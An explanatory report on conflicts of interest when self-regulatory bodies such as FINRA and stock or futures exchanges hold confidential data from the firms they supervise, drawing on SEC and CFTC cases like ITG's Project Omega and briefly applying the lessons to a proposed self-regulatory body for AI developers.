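# Conflicts of interest when self-regulatory bodies hold confidential data from the firms they oversee

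## Self-regulatory bodies, the data they hold and the source of the conflict

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for firms in its own industry, with or without a government agency above it. To supervise those firms, it collects non-public information from them, known here as regulatory data. A conflict of interest arises when the body, its owners or its staff also compete with the supervised firms or sell to them. Someone who sees a rival's regulatory data as a supervisor could then use it to win business, set prices, design products, trade, or weaken the rival.

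Most of the precedents come from finance. US law has relied on SROs to police the securities industry since the 1930s, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that oversees them, has written at length about their conflicts of interest. The same problem is now appearing among AI companies, but with different data.

### How FINRA and the exchanges work

Every US broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers or on its own account, must belong to an SRO. The main one is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private not-for-profit organisation that oversees about 3,200 firms and some 630,000 people who work for them, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Stock exchanges such as the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq are also SROs. A company can choose among exchanges' rules when it decides where to list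 its shares, but brokers have no such choice about FINRA, as Thomas points out in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026).

The firms pay for their own supervision. FINRA had operating revenue of $1.66 billion in 2025, of which 60% came from regulatory fees, such as levies on trading and gross income. Another 23% came from charges for specific services, including registrations and qualification exams, and 17% from contract work, much of it for other regulators. That year FINRA's board, on which member firms have seats, approved $150 million in rebates to the firms.

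FINRA has no subpoena power, so it relies on its Rule 8210, which lets its staff inspect and copy a firm's books, records and accounts for an investigation, complaint, examination or proceeding. According to FINRA's *Information and Testimony Requests*, the rule covers anything in the firm's possession, custody or control, and a firm generally controls a document if it has the right or the ability to get it on demand. Staff can ask for more than the records that regulations require a firm to keep, and a firm that refuses or gives incomplete answers risks expulsion, as the law firm Gray Reed explains in *Mr. Worldwide*. FINRA reminded its members in *Regulatory Notice 25-11* that being abroad does not excuse them from complying.

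A firm that thinks a request is too broad can do little to contest it. In June 2026, two outside experts recommended that FINRA let firms challenge Rule 8210 requests before a neutral decision-maker, according to National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program*. FINRA's chief executive promised to draw on the recommendations but said the work would take time.

The SEC examines FINRA, oversees its budget, governance and pay, and has the final say on its rules. FINRA must file a substantial rule change for public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. A firm can appeal a sanction inside the SRO, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

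### From clubs to companies

Organised trading in New York dates from 1792, when brokers signed the Buttonwood Agreement and promised to prefer one another when buying and selling. For well over a century, the law treated exchanges as private clubs, as Jennings recounts in *Self-Regulation in the Securities Industry* (1964). Exchanges wrote their own rules, which courts enforced as a contract among the members. They also controlled their own information, and in 1926 the Supreme Court held that an exchange could supply its price quotations to one customer and refuse them to another, as any private seller of news could.

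The crash of 1929 and the hearings that exposed the NYSE's failure to investigate market manipulation ended the exchanges' independence. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required them to register with the SEC and act as SROs. Dealers who traded off the exchanges had no comparable body. They had formed a voluntary association, but only 1,700 of about 6,000 dealers joined, according to the SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004). The Maloney Act of 1938 gave such associations legal status, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, was formed under it.

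Membership of NASD was voluntary in name, but members could deal with non-member firms only on the terms they gave the general public. A dealer who stayed out could therefore hardly make money in most of the business. By the end of 1962, NASD had 4,771 members, or 83% of the firms registered with the SEC.

Congress left much of the supervision of trading to the industry because direct federal supervision looked expensive, and trading was complicated enough that it seemed better to have people close to it write and enforce the rules. SROs could also hold firms to ethical standards stricter than the SEC's own requirements. Cost is still a concern. A bill in the House of Representatives would move FINRA's rulemaking, examination and enforcement powers to the SEC, and The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* quotes experts who ask whether the SEC has the capacity. But relying on industry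 expertise also creates a risk for firms that hand over data, because people who understand trading well enough to supervise it also understand what a rival's records are worth.

For a long time, the SEC supervised SROs only weakly. Jennings called it "a rather tame watchdog", and in thirty years it had only once changed an exchange's rules itself instead of waiting for the industry to act. A large SEC study of 1961–1963 concluded that SROs naturally tend to protect their members, and that they regulate less effectively when the SEC is not watching closely.

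While the exchanges were clubs, the main worry was leniency. Demutualisation, in which an exchange changes from a club owned by its members into a company owned by shareholders, raised others. By 2004 the SEC had approved rule changes that let several SROs convert. The exchanges commonly said that they needed to respond faster to competition, and the SEC capped the stake that any one member could control. In a release that year, which also proposed governance rules and described some alternative structures, the SEC said it was still concerned that a shareholder-owned exchange might spend too little on regulation, or might use its disciplinary powers to raise money from members that ran competing trading systems.

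Exchanges also began to sell the quotation and trading data that brokers had to give them by law, and some had businesses that overlapped with those of their members. For example, in 2001 the Pacific Exchange proposed to make an electronic market called ArcaEx its facility for trading shares. ArcaEx owned a broker, Wave Securities, which would bring in orders from customers outside the exchange and route orders to other markets. The Pacific Exchange would therefore have supervised both Wave and Wave's competitors. The SEC noted that an exchange in this position might give its own broker advantages over other members, such as greater access to information. It approved the plan on condition that the Pacific Exchange was not the SRO primarily responsible for examining Wave, and it put Wave's order routing under the same non-discrimination duties as the exchange itself.

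### What the body can see

Four kinds of regulatory data matter most in securities. The last column below gives plausible uses, not documented cases.

| Regulatory data | How an exchange or FINRA gets it | Why a competitor would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and trades | Surveillance of trading; reports that brokers must file | To work out a rival's trading strategy, see where it sends its orders or, if the data is fresh, trade ahead of it |
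| Customer positions | Inspection of a broker's accounts | To find the clients most worth approaching, and to learn who may soon have to sell |
| Finances | Regular financial and operational reports | To judge how long a rival could survive a price cut, or when it will need capital |
| Examination findings | Visits, document requests and testimony | To learn where a rival's systems and controls are weak, and whether an enforcement case may be coming |

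These kinds of data stay useful for different lengths of time. Information about an unexecuted order may lose its value within seconds, whereas a finding about poor controls stays useful until the firm fixes them.

Order data is also the most concentrated. FINRA processed an average of 884.9 billion market events a day in 2025 and ran cross-market surveillance for 26 SROs, so one organisation holds records from exchanges that compete with one another. Brokers and exchanges also report to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central record of orders and trades in US shares and options. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, 29 SROs jointly own it. On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of it, citing cost, funding and governance. The proposed rule would also restrict the data to authorised regulatory staff and to regulatory purposes.

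### Three forms of the conflict

It helps to separate three forms of the conflict, because a remedy for one may leave the others untouched.

A self-regulatory body has a business conflict when it competes with the firms it supervises or sells to them. Nasdaq was in this position while NASD owned it. Brokers had to publish their best prices through an SRO, and for Nasdaq shares in the late 1990s that effectively meant Nasdaq. The requirement also affected electronic communications networks, private systems that matched buyers with sellers and took trading away from Nasdaq. When Nasdaq planned a new trading system called SuperMontage, some users objected that they would have to give their quotes to a competitor that was also a regulator. The SEC made NASD provide a separate place to post quotes before SuperMontage could start. By its own account, the SEC acted because of the potential for abuse,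 without waiting for proof that Nasdaq had exploited anyone's quotes.

In a control conflict, the body's owners or board members are rivals of the supervised firm, though the body itself may have no business of its own. The best-known example is also from NASD. In 1996 the SEC found that market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell a share at quoted prices, had substantial influence over NASD's boards and its disciplinary process. They were strongly represented on the district committees that decided whether to start disciplinary cases, while day-trading firms that made heavy use of Nasdaq's system for small orders had no comparable representation. NASD staff put those day-trading firms through special "sweep" examinations and pursued market makers far less aggressively. The finding concerned skewed enforcement and does not show that market makers exploited the day-trading firms'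 records. But a committee has to look at the evidence to decide whether to bring a case, so market makers on the committees could have seen evidence about their rivals.

A large customer can have similar influence without a seat. In 2003 one member paid about 47% of the transaction charges collected by the National Stock Exchange, one of the smaller US exchanges.

The 1996 case led to a board on which public members outnumber industry members. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), its board now has 22 to 25 seats, with one for the chief executive, ten for the industry and the rest for the public. The small news site Bureaucracy Times reported in *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) that FINRA asked the SEC in November 2026 to let industry members outnumber public members by one or two. FINRA argues that circumstances have changed, chiefly because NASD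 sold Nasdaq in 2006. It adds that professional staff control enforcement decisions and that its audit committee would keep a public majority.

The sale deals well with the business conflict that Nasdaq created, but less well with the control conflict, because governors from member firms still compete with other firms that FINRA supervises. How much this matters for confidential data depends on whether governors ever see information about named firms.

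A staff conflict arises when individuals move between the body and a competitor or divide their time between the two. FINRA invites people from member firms onto its committees and working groups, and says they can also serve as adjudicators in certain disciplinary matters. (FINRA cites adjudication "without member involvement" in defending its board proposal, but this presumably describes only some stages or types of case.) An adjudicator from a member firm may read evidence about another firm and then return to work at his own. He can remember something useful without copying a file, and may later use it without realizing.

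All three forms can arise in AI. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Third-party evaluators are organisations other than the developer that test its models or examine its safety practices. They may need confidential safety data, meaning non-public test results, incident records, safeguard designs, monitoring logs and model access that bear on a system's safety. An evaluator that also sells AI products has a business conflict when it asks for such data. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body, and Thomas has proposed a federally supervised SRO for the industry. His design would give every member firm a board seat and second research and safety staff from developers to the committees that write audit rules. This would create both a control conflict and a staff conflict, which he would offset with independent directors,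 whistleblower protections and a government agency willing to intervene. He also expects the SRO to have perhaps a dozen members, whereas FINRA has thousands, so almost any file that reached the board would concern a direct competitor of the firms that most directors represent.

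## Listing the ways supervised data can be turned to advantage

When a firm knows that a self-regulatory body has a conflict of interest, a conflict register helps it work out what to guard against. The register is a table with a row for each kind of regulatory data, showing who could gain from the data, how they would use it and what trace that use would leave.

Starting with the data is easiest, because a self-regulatory body can list what it collects more reliably than its staff can list their own temptations. For each item, the body can then ask how long it stays useful and who could make money from it in that time. The list should describe each possible misuse concretely enough for someone to check later whether it happened. "Misuse of order data" is too vague, but "the pricing team offers rebates to brokers who use a rival exchange" can be checked. The trace each misuse would leave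 is the hardest part to fill in honestly. If it would leave none, nobody can count on catching it afterwards, so the body has to keep the data away from the people who could gain.

Below is a short register for an exchange whose members compete with one another. Its entries are illustrations, not findings.

| Regulatory data | Who could gain | Act | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where each broker sends its orders | The exchange's pricing team | Offer rebates to brokers who use a rival exchange | Database queries shortly before a price change |
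| Unexecuted orders | A trading desk at the exchange or a member firm | Trade ahead of the orders or against them | A data connection to the desk; trades that repeatedly follow the arrival of orders |
| Customer positions | A member's salespeople | Approach another broker's best clients | Very little, unless a client complains |
| Finances | A rival dealer | Cut prices when the firm is short of capital | Almost none beyond the timing |
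| Examination findings | Members who sit on a disciplinary committee | Press for repeated inspections of a competitor | Requests and inspection days per firm, compared with similar firms |

Most of the evidence on how such acts work comes from alternative trading systems, private venues that match buyers and sellers of shares without being exchanges. Many are dark pools, which don't display the orders they hold. Their operators are not SROs. Under the definition cited in the SEC's (2015) order against the broker ITG, such a venue does not govern its subscribers' conduct beyond their trading there, and can discipline them only by excluding them. But the operators hold confidential orders from firms that they or their affiliates compete with or sell to. SEC rules require them to protect this information and allow only employees who run the system or check its compliance to see it.

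### Products, prices and clients

A company with access to a competitor's data can use it to improve its own product. The SEC (2012) brought such a case against eBX, a Boston firm that ran a dark pool called LeveL. eBX told subscribers that their orders would stay confidential, but it had hired an outside technology firm to run the pool, and that firm also had a business routing orders for its own customers. From February 2008, the routing business used some subscribers' confidential data. That November, eBX signed a new agreement that let the routing business remember and use every subscriber's unexecuted orders. The routing business could then tell whether LeveL held a good match for a customer's order or whether another venue might offer a better price, and it began to fill far more of its orders than other subscribers did. eBX paid an $800,000 penalty.

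The outside firm was Lava Trading, a unit of Citigroup, which was an investor in eBX, according to a summary of a Wall Street Journal report in the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Dark Pool SEC Settle*. The SEC's *Citigroup Business Unit Charged With Failing to Protect Confidential Subscriber Data* (2014) reports that another Citigroup unit, LavaFlow, let Lava Trading's router use information about hidden orders on LavaFlow's trading system without its subscribers' consent. Over three years the router executed more than 400 million shares based partly on that information. LavaFlow paid $5 million, including $2.15 million in repayment and interest for a separate failure to register as a broker.

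In both cases, the information passed from one computer system to another, and the benefit was a better routing service. A competitor would have seen the service improve but could not have known whether good engineering was the reason.

The use of supervised data in pricing can be even harder to trace. In an invented example, an exchange collects order records from brokers to supervise them, and the records show which brokers send orders to a rival exchange. The pricing team obtains the records and offers those brokers a rebate for each share they send to its own exchange. After paying the rebate, the exchange keeps $0.001 a share of its trading fees. If the rebates bring in 10 million shares a day, the exchange makes $10,000 a day, or about $2.5 million over 252 trading days.

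With confidential regulatory data, the exchange can avoid paying higher rebates to brokers who already send it their orders. Suppose it handles 50 million shares a day from these brokers. Without the data, it could still offer the rebates, but it would have to raise them for these brokers too. An increase of $0.0005 a share would cost $25,000 a day, and the plan would lose $15,000 a day overall.

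A US exchange has to file its fees with the SEC and may not discriminate unfairly between members, so the pricing team couldn't name the brokers it wanted, but it could set a volume threshold that few others would meet. The SEC worried about something similar in 2004, when it described an exchange offering all its members a feature designed to favour its own broker. The exchange could also say that it learned where brokers send their orders from its salespeople, who can find out a good deal by asking them. To show that the team had used confidential data, an investigator would probably need a record of the database query or a message that mentioned it.

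Liquidnet, which ran a dark pool for large institutional investors and promised them as much anonymity as possible, used their confidential data to find clients. In 2009 it opened a separate desk to serve companies, their controlling shareholders and private investment firms. The SEC (2014) found that Liquidnet let the desk's staff see what subscribers were doing in the pool until late 2011. The staff told companies about investors who had recently shown an interest in their shares, including where those investors were based, roughly how much money they managed and how they invested. They also advised companies on which investors to meet, and told customers when the pool held enough interest to make a trade worthwhile. Liquidnet paid $2 million without admitting or denying the findings.

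Liquidnet used its subscribers' activity as a selling point with other customers, not to take clients from those subscribers. An SRO that inspects a broker's accounts sees the names and holdings of the broker's own clients, which are more directly useful to a competitor. A member firm that obtained the list would know whom to call, and the calls would look like ordinary selling. The misuse might go unnoticed unless a client wondered how the caller knew so much.

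### Trading on a firm's orders

ITG advertised itself as an "agency-only" broker, meaning it traded for its customers and never on its own account. It also ran POSIT, one of the first dark pools. From April 2010 to July 2011, it operated a secret trading desk called Project Omega. ITG admitted the facts in the SEC order.

Until December 2010, Omega took a live feed from software used by ITG's sales and support teams. The feed showed the customer, the share, whether the customer was buying or selling, the size of the order, how much of it ITG had already filled, and the target price. Omega used the feed to earn the spread, the gap between the highest price buyers are offering and the lowest price sellers will accept.

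In an example from the SEC, a brokerage firm sends ITG an order to buy a share for which the best bid is $10.00 and the best offer $10.02. Omega sees the order and buys the share for $10.00 on a public market. ITG's software then routes the order to POSIT, where Omega sells the customer the share for $10.02 and keeps the two cents.

This worked only if the customer's order was set to pay the full $10.02, so one of Omega's programmers checked with colleagues across ITG that the selected customers' orders had that setting. In some cases where trades went through at the midpoint, the executive in charge told his team to find out why.

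A second strategy used a feed of customers' completed trades in other dark pools. If a customer had just traded at the midpoint in one of them, Omega inferred that there might be more demand at that price. It bought on a public market for $10.00 and sold in the dark pool for $10.01.

Omega traded about 1.3 billion shares, including some 262 million with POSIT subscribers. Its gross revenue was $2,081,304, or roughly $0.0016 a share. ITG had to give up that revenue and pay $256,532 in interest and an $18 million penalty, which the SEC (2015) called its largest to date against an alternative trading system.

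ITG's compliance department had prohibited Omega in writing from seeing customers' orders, in April 2010 and again in June. But the executive who ran Omega was also responsible for POSIT and for ITG's trading algorithms, and he kept his access to subscribers' data. Omega's designated supervisor spent 75–80% of his time in his old job, working on those algorithms for customers. At least 140 ITG employees had access to confidential information about POSIT subscribers, including three interns paid by the hour.

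The executive misled the compliance department about how Omega traded. The truth came out in December 2010, after ITG's chief executive asked two colleagues to gather information for a presentation to the board. ITG suspended the desk, reprimanded the executive who had misled compliance, and let the desk resume trading around 21 December without the customer-order feed. Omega could still see who POSIT's subscribers were and choose which of them to trade with. ITG didn't tell its customers or the SEC.

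There was plenty of evidence of what Omega had done, but all of it was inside ITG. It included the data connections, the requests to other teams and an analysis of profits by customer. Subscribers didn't know whom they were trading with, so a customer who paid $10.02 had little reason to suspect its own broker.

### Burdening rivals and favouring members

An SRO can also harm a firm through supervision itself. A broad demand for documents can take up a lot of managers' and lawyers' time, even if the SRO learns nothing from the answers. Regulatory data helps the SRO choose what to demand. For example, if an earlier examination found poor record-keeping, a follow-up is easy to justify.

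The closest precedent is the NASD's pursuit of day-trading firms. The SEC's 1996 report contrasted this with the NASD's lax enforcement of the rule that market makers must honour their quotes. An SEC appendix also covers obstacles to membership, so a body may be able to burden a competitor even before it joins.

The best evidence of selective enforcement is statistical. An outsider can compare how many information requests, inspection days and disciplinary cases different firms face, adjusting for their size. A disparity is not conclusive, because firms that break more rules should attract more attention. The evidence is stronger if the body is also lenient with competitors of the firms it scrutinises most.

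A self-regulatory body can also pass data to a favoured member. In 2004 the SEC noted concerns that exchanges under competitive pressure might favour key participants to keep them trading there. ITG did something similar with its customers. In a second case against the company, the SEC (2018) found that from 2010 to 2015 ITG sent out daily reports listing the previous day's 100 most active stocks in POSIT. ITG told some high-frequency trading firms that they could use the reports to spot unmet demand in the pool, although it had assured subscribers that it would not signal their trading intentions. ITG paid $12 million, this time without admitting or denying the findings.

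According to the SEC, the reports ranked stocks and did not name customers. Even so, they could help a fast trader guess what large investors were still trying to buy or sell. A register should therefore include summaries and rankings made from regulatory data as well as the original files.

Individual employees can pass on data for their own reasons. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, brought a case over leaks at the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX). The court order, which the CFTC described in 2020, found that two NYMEX employees had repeatedly given a broker confidential information between 2008 and 2010, including the parties, prices and volumes of crude oil and natural gas trades. The broker allegedly repaid them with meals, drinks and entertainment, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC Continues Insider Trading Enforcement* (2020).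 The settlement carried a $4 million penalty.

The leaks had left traces that NYMEX apparently failed to follow up. Recordings often captured the disclosures, and the exchange left an anonymous complaint uninvestigated for over a year, according to the CFTC allegations summarised in Gibson Dunn's *CFTC Settles Its Fourth Insider Trading Action*. NYMEX even promoted one of the employees and had him train colleagues in confidentiality after customers had complained about him, as described in ArentFox Schiff's *CFTC’s First Enforcement Action Against an Exchange (NYMEX) for CEA Violations*. (Staff who change jobs can carry information away too, and usually leave even less behind.)

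### Why proven cases at SROs are scarce

NYMEX polices its own market, so this is probably the closest to a proven case at an SRO. But the CFTC held NYMEX responsible as an employer and did not find that it had used the information to win business. The two employees also worked in operations, and customers had apparently submitted the trades for processing, not supervision.

There seems to be no proven case in US finance of an SRO using regulatory data for its own commercial gain. Some cases come close, such as the SEC's 2012 action against the New York Stock Exchange for giving paying customers market data before the public, which SEC Actions' *Another Market Operator Is Charged With Providing An Information Edge* mentions. Another is the exchanges' sale of the market data that brokers must give them. Blanc (2007), a lawyer who had represented some of the companies involved, worries in *Intermarket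 Competition and Monopoly Power in the U.S. Stock Markets* that large investors will buy faster access to this data at prices small investors can't afford. But these sales differ from secretly using a firm's inspection file, because the exchanges sold the data openly and the SEC's staff approved some of the fees.

One explanation for the lack of cases is that misuse is rare. SROs have good reasons to avoid it. The SEC examines them and could act against them, and an exchange caught exploiting its members' records would put a large business at risk. FINRA has also had less to gain since the sale of Nasdaq.

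The other explanation is that misuse is hard to detect, and the cases against trading venues give this some support. Liquidnet's misuse lasted nearly three years, and ITG sent its daily reports for about five. Project Omega ran for 15 months, and the SEC's order came four years after it closed. SEC examiners, not its subscribers, first noticed Liquidnet's problem.

These cases were also easier to prove. The operators had built data connections, signed agreements or written sales software that investigators could find. The rule they broke limits who may see the data, so the SEC could establish a violation by showing that the wrong employees had access. An SRO's supervisors, however, are supposed to have access, so if one of them mentions a broker's order flow to a colleague in the pricing team, the access log will look normal.

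The two explanations probably apply to different acts. A secret trading desk at an SRO would need staff, capital and a data feed, so the lack of any known example is modest evidence that such desks are rare. It is much weaker evidence that SROs rarely use confidential data to set prices, design products or tip off a salesperson, because these uses might never produce a case even if they were common.

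The venue cases are also a poor basis for estimating the risk at SROs, because dark pools competed for customers every day and their operators were under less scrutiny than an exchange. The cases do show that a promise of confidentiality, a legal duty and a written internal ban can all fail together, and for fairly small sums. Omega's entire revenue was less than the hypothetical exchange would make from its rebates in one year.

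### When firms hold back

A self-regulatory body can do harm even if it never misuses the data it holds, because firms that think a competitor may see their data have a reason to hand over less.

An SRO with powers like FINRA's can compel a firm to produce documents, so outright refusal is risky. But a cautious firm can read each request as narrowly as possible, send every answer through its lawyers, discuss problems by phone instead of writing reports, and stop volunteering early warnings. The SRO will then learn of problems later, and may take the thinner record to mean that the firm has fewer of them. This harms an honest SRO as much as a dishonest one, because firms respond to what they fear might happen. For example, traders objected to giving Nasdaq their quotes for SuperMontage before the system had started.

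How much firms withhold is hard to measure directly, because nobody can count the reports they never wrote. The behavior of ITG's customers is indirect evidence, because they could take their orders elsewhere. ITG's US trading volume fell by 32%, from 197 million shares a day to 134 million, in August 2015, the month of the Omega settlement, according to Finance Magnates' *ITG Sees Its August 2015 Trading Volumes Fall Substantially*. Industry-wide volume rose by 18% that month, according to Mondo Visione. In October, ITG (2015) reported 122 million shares a day, down from 206 million a year earlier.

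ITG linked at least some of this to the settlement. ITG (2016) listed customers' reactions to the settlement as a business risk, and Finance Magnates' *ITG November 2015 Volumes Incur Consecutive Monthly Decline* quoted its interim chief executive on progress in winning customers back. A year after the settlement, volume was lower still, at 107 million shares a day.

There were other possible causes besides the settlement. ITG had an outage at a US data centre in August 2015, for which it later received an insurance payment. July 2015 was also an unusually busy month to measure from, since ITG had handled only 143 million shares a day in July 2014 (ITG, 2015).

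Even if lost trust caused most of the fall, ITG's customers were reacting to misuse the company had admitted, and suspicion alone would presumably have a weaker effect. Supervised firms also can't leave as ITG's customers could, so any loss of trust would instead affect what they tell the body, which is much harder to measure.

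## Limiting what the data may be used for

The basic way to reassure firms that hand over regulatory data is a use limit, a rule that the body may use the data only to regulate. This goes further than a promise of confidentiality, which only stops the body from showing the data to outsiders. For example, an exchange could keep brokers' order records confidential but still exploit them by having its pricing team study them and adjust the exchange's rebates.

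Whoever drafts a use limit has to decide which data it covers, which uses it forbids, whether anyone can consent to other uses, and what exceptions to allow.

Deciding which data the limit should cover is difficult because an exchange often uses the same information for two purposes. It matches a broker's order with another order, and its surveillance staff also check the order for signs of manipulation. If the limit covers only data collected for supervision, the exchange can argue that the order is exempt because it was received for trading. The NYMEX leaks, for instance, involved trades that customers had apparently submitted for processing.

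A rule can either list forbidden uses of the data or permit its use only for regulation. A list is easier to enforce, but people will find uses that it leaves out. A ban on using the data for marketing, for example, would not obviously stop a trading desk from using it. Permitting only regulation avoids such gaps, but the body may stretch the meaning of "regulation".

### The SEC's proposal of 2004

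The SEC chose the single-purpose approach in November 2004, when it proposed new rules for exchanges and for dealers' associations such as NASD. *Fair Administration and Governance of Self-Regulatory Organizations* (Release 34-50699) would have required each SRO to keep its regulatory programme independent of its market and other businesses, in either a separate company or a separate department. It would also have required SROs to spend regulatory fees and fines only on regulation, not on dividends or executives' pay.

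Under the SEC's proposal, only people directly involved in regulation would have been allowed to see regulatory information. They included the responsible staff, directors handling a matter such as a disciplinary appeal, and contractors to the extent their task required. The SRO would also have needed procedures to stop anyone from using the information for another purpose, and everyone covered by those procedures would have had to agree to follow them. The proposal made no exception for firms that consented.

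It was more lenient about information that brokers submit in order to trade. An SRO would have had to keep this confidential too, but could have released it with the consent of the person concerned. It could also have released totals if recipients couldn't identify anyone from them, even by reverse engineering. The SEC described no matching ban on the SRO's own use of trading information, so a pricing team might have been free to study brokers' orders.

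The SEC's proposal would have required policies "reasonably designed" to prevent misuse, so an SRO with sensible procedures might have complied even if an employee evaded them. But the SEC could have acted against weak procedures without proving that anyone had misused a file, which is often the hardest thing to show.

The SEC thought that existing law already implied these duties, but that growing competition might make an explicit ban necessary. It asked whether the rules should also protect what companies tell an exchange when they apply to list their shares, and whether an SRO should be free to release information that someone else had already made public.

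Several trading organisations complained that the governance requirements would make it harder to recruit the best people, according to Markets Media's *Flashback Friday SEC Raises Stakes in Self-Regulation*. Archipelago, which ran ArcaEx, sent the SEC a joint letter with Nasdaq and four other exchanges. According to Investment Executive's *Securities group likes SEC's SRO governance plan* (2004), the Securities Industry Association, which represented brokers, welcomed the review but questioned how SROs used market-data fees to fund themselves. The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, supported separating regulation from commercial interests.

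None of these objections concerned the limit on how the data could be used. The exchanges may have accepted the principle or cared more about who sat on their boards.

The SEC (2005) extended the comment deadline to March 2005 but appears never to have adopted the rules. In that case, SROs still have whatever duties existing law implies, but a firm that suspects misuse has no general SEC rule of this kind to cite.

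### The CFTC's rules on consent

The CFTC adopted a limit on how data may be used, rule 38.7. It proposed the rule in *Core Principles and Other Requirements for Designated Contract Markets* (2010), after the Dodd-Frank Act overhauled financial regulation. The rule applies to designated contract markets, the exchanges on which futures trade. These exchanges must have the authority to collect information and examine their members' books, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

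Rule 38.7, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Prohibited use of data collected for regulatory purposes*, bars an exchange from using "for business or marketing purposes" any proprietary data or personal information that it collects to fulfil its regulatory obligations, unless the person who supplied the data "clearly consents". The rule forbids the use itself, so good procedures would presumably be no defence.

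FindLaw's *Prohibited use of data collected for regulatory purposes* shows that the exchange may not make access to its trading facility depend on that consent. Without this rule, the exchange could put a consent clause in its membership agreement, and any broker that needed the market would have to sign. The exchange may share the data with other futures exchanges and swap platforms where regulation requires it.

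Rule 37.7, which dates from 2013, sets similar terms for swap execution facilities, the platforms on which traders buy and sell swaps. It is slightly broader because it protects access to "market services" as well as to the market, according to CustomsMobile (2013). A platform therefore couldn't admit a trader who refused consent and then deny him a service it offered everyone else. It is less clear whether rule 38.7 prevents this.

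Neither provision mentions discounts. Suppose an exchange charges $1.00 a contract, or $0.90 to brokers that let it use their regulatory data for marketing. A broker that trades 10,000 contracts a day would pay an extra $1,000 a day if it refused, or $252,000 over 252 trading days. Brokers that refused would still have access to the market, but many would agree in order to get the lower fee.

Under both rules, consent comes from the person from whom the exchange collects or receives the data. A broker's records include information about its clients, so the broker might be able to agree to marketing uses of that information without the clients being asked. A firm under investigation is also badly placed to refuse consent to the body investigating it.

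The SEC's 2004 approach to regulatory information, which had no consent exception, would have avoided these problems. But it would also have blocked uses a firm might want, such as a paid service that compares its error rate with those of similar firms. A compromise would be to let firms consent to a specific product, but never to commercial use in general, and to let them withdraw consent later.

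### FINRA's bond data service

A use limit is harder to apply when a body collects data in order to sell it, as FINRA proposed to do with corporate bond data.

When a company issues bonds, the underwriters who sell them to investors compile reference data, such as the issuer's name, the bond's identification numbers and its terms. Trading platforms can't list a bond without this data, and trading is usually heaviest in the first hours and days after the bond is issued. In *Bloomberg L.P. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, the ruling on the plan, Wilkins (2022) explains that the data company Bloomberg usually received the data before its competitors because underwriters chose to cooperate with it. Other vendors had to piece the data together from several sources. Underwriters were reluctant to send the data to everyone because wider distribution raised the risk of errors.

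In October 2018 a 23-member SEC advisory committee that included investors, dealers and data vendors unanimously recommended that FINRA set up a central service for data on new bonds. In March 2019 FINRA filed a plan that would require underwriters to report 32 items about each new bond before trading began. It proposed to charge subscribers $250 a month to use the data internally and $6,000 a month for the right to pass it on. Commenters asked FINRA to justify those prices, so it withdrew them and said it would propose fees separately.

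SEC staff approved the plan in December 2019. In its *Petition for Review*, Bloomberg accused FINRA of using its regulatory authority to "compel, centralize, and sell" data that private vendors already offered. The commissioners reviewed the plan again from the beginning and approved it in January 2021. Bloomberg later argued in court that a "quasi-governmental monopoly" would replace competing vendors, and that underwriters would have less reason to give those vendors data. FINRA had consulted eleven firms, four of them data vendors, and Bloomberg said this research had mostly given Bloomberg's rivals a chance to complain.

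Bloomberg then went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which rejected the argument about competition in August 2022. Wilkins, writing for the court, found that the service would supplement private vendors, not displace them. Bloomberg had acknowledged that customers wanted more items than FINRA planned to collect, and underwriters could keep giving the extra items to vendors. The SEC also pointed to a similar service for municipal bonds, approved in 2008, which had not ended competition in that market.

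But Bloomberg won on costs. It had complained that nobody knew what the service would cost or who would pay for it. The SEC answered that it could reject an unreasonable fee later. The court pointed out that by then FINRA would already have spent the money, and either subscribers or FINRA's member firms would have to cover it. The court told the SEC to address the problem but left the approval in force.

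FINRA estimated that its proposed corporate bond new issue reference service would cost about $1.3 million to build and $700,000 a year to run (Asquith, 2024, *Proposed Rule Change to Establish a Corporate Bond New Issue Reference Service*). Asquith, FINRA's corporate secretary, said FINRA would base its fees on cost and, if the SEC rejected them, would pay for development from its reserves without raising its charges to members. Bloomberg (2024), in a letter with the same title, replied that FINRA had understated the costs at least sevenfold and that economists Bloomberg had hired could not find the basis for FINRA's figures. FINRA's page on the plan listed no further SEC decision as of April 2026.

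### Is a compulsory data product regulation or business?

The court was reviewing the SEC's reasoning, so it did not have to draw a general line between regulation and business. A rule that permits only regulatory uses would probably not have stopped FINRA. FINRA proposed to collect the data specifically to distribute it, rather than to sell old inspection files, and it argued that wider distribution would make the market work better. An SRO could defend many other products in the same way if it wrote them into its rules before collecting the data.

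A more useful question is who could lose from the product. The underwriters would lose little confidentiality, because the 32 items describe the bond and reveal nothing about an underwriter's clients or finances, and investors need most of them anyway. Underwriters would lose more from a product that showed how many bonds each of them had failed to sell, even if FINRA collected the figures under the same rule.

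The data vendors have more to lose, because FINRA can compel underwriters to report while Bloomberg has to persuade them. A use limit designed to protect supervised firms does little about this competition problem. How serious the problem is depends partly on the price. At the fees FINRA first proposed, ten subscribers with the right to pass the data on would have brought in $720,000 a year, just over its estimate of the running costs. If those costs were actually seven times that estimate, FINRA would need almost 70 such subscribers. Otherwise it would have to charge more or cover the loss from other income, which comes largely from firms that are required to pay.

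FINRA says it would use its reserves only if it couldn't recover development costs through fees. Its financial principles allow it to spend reserves on regulatory operations or to "otherwise improve markets", a phrase that could cover many products. The SEC's 2004 proposal on regulatory funds would not clearly have prevented such spending, because that would also have depended on what counts as regulation.

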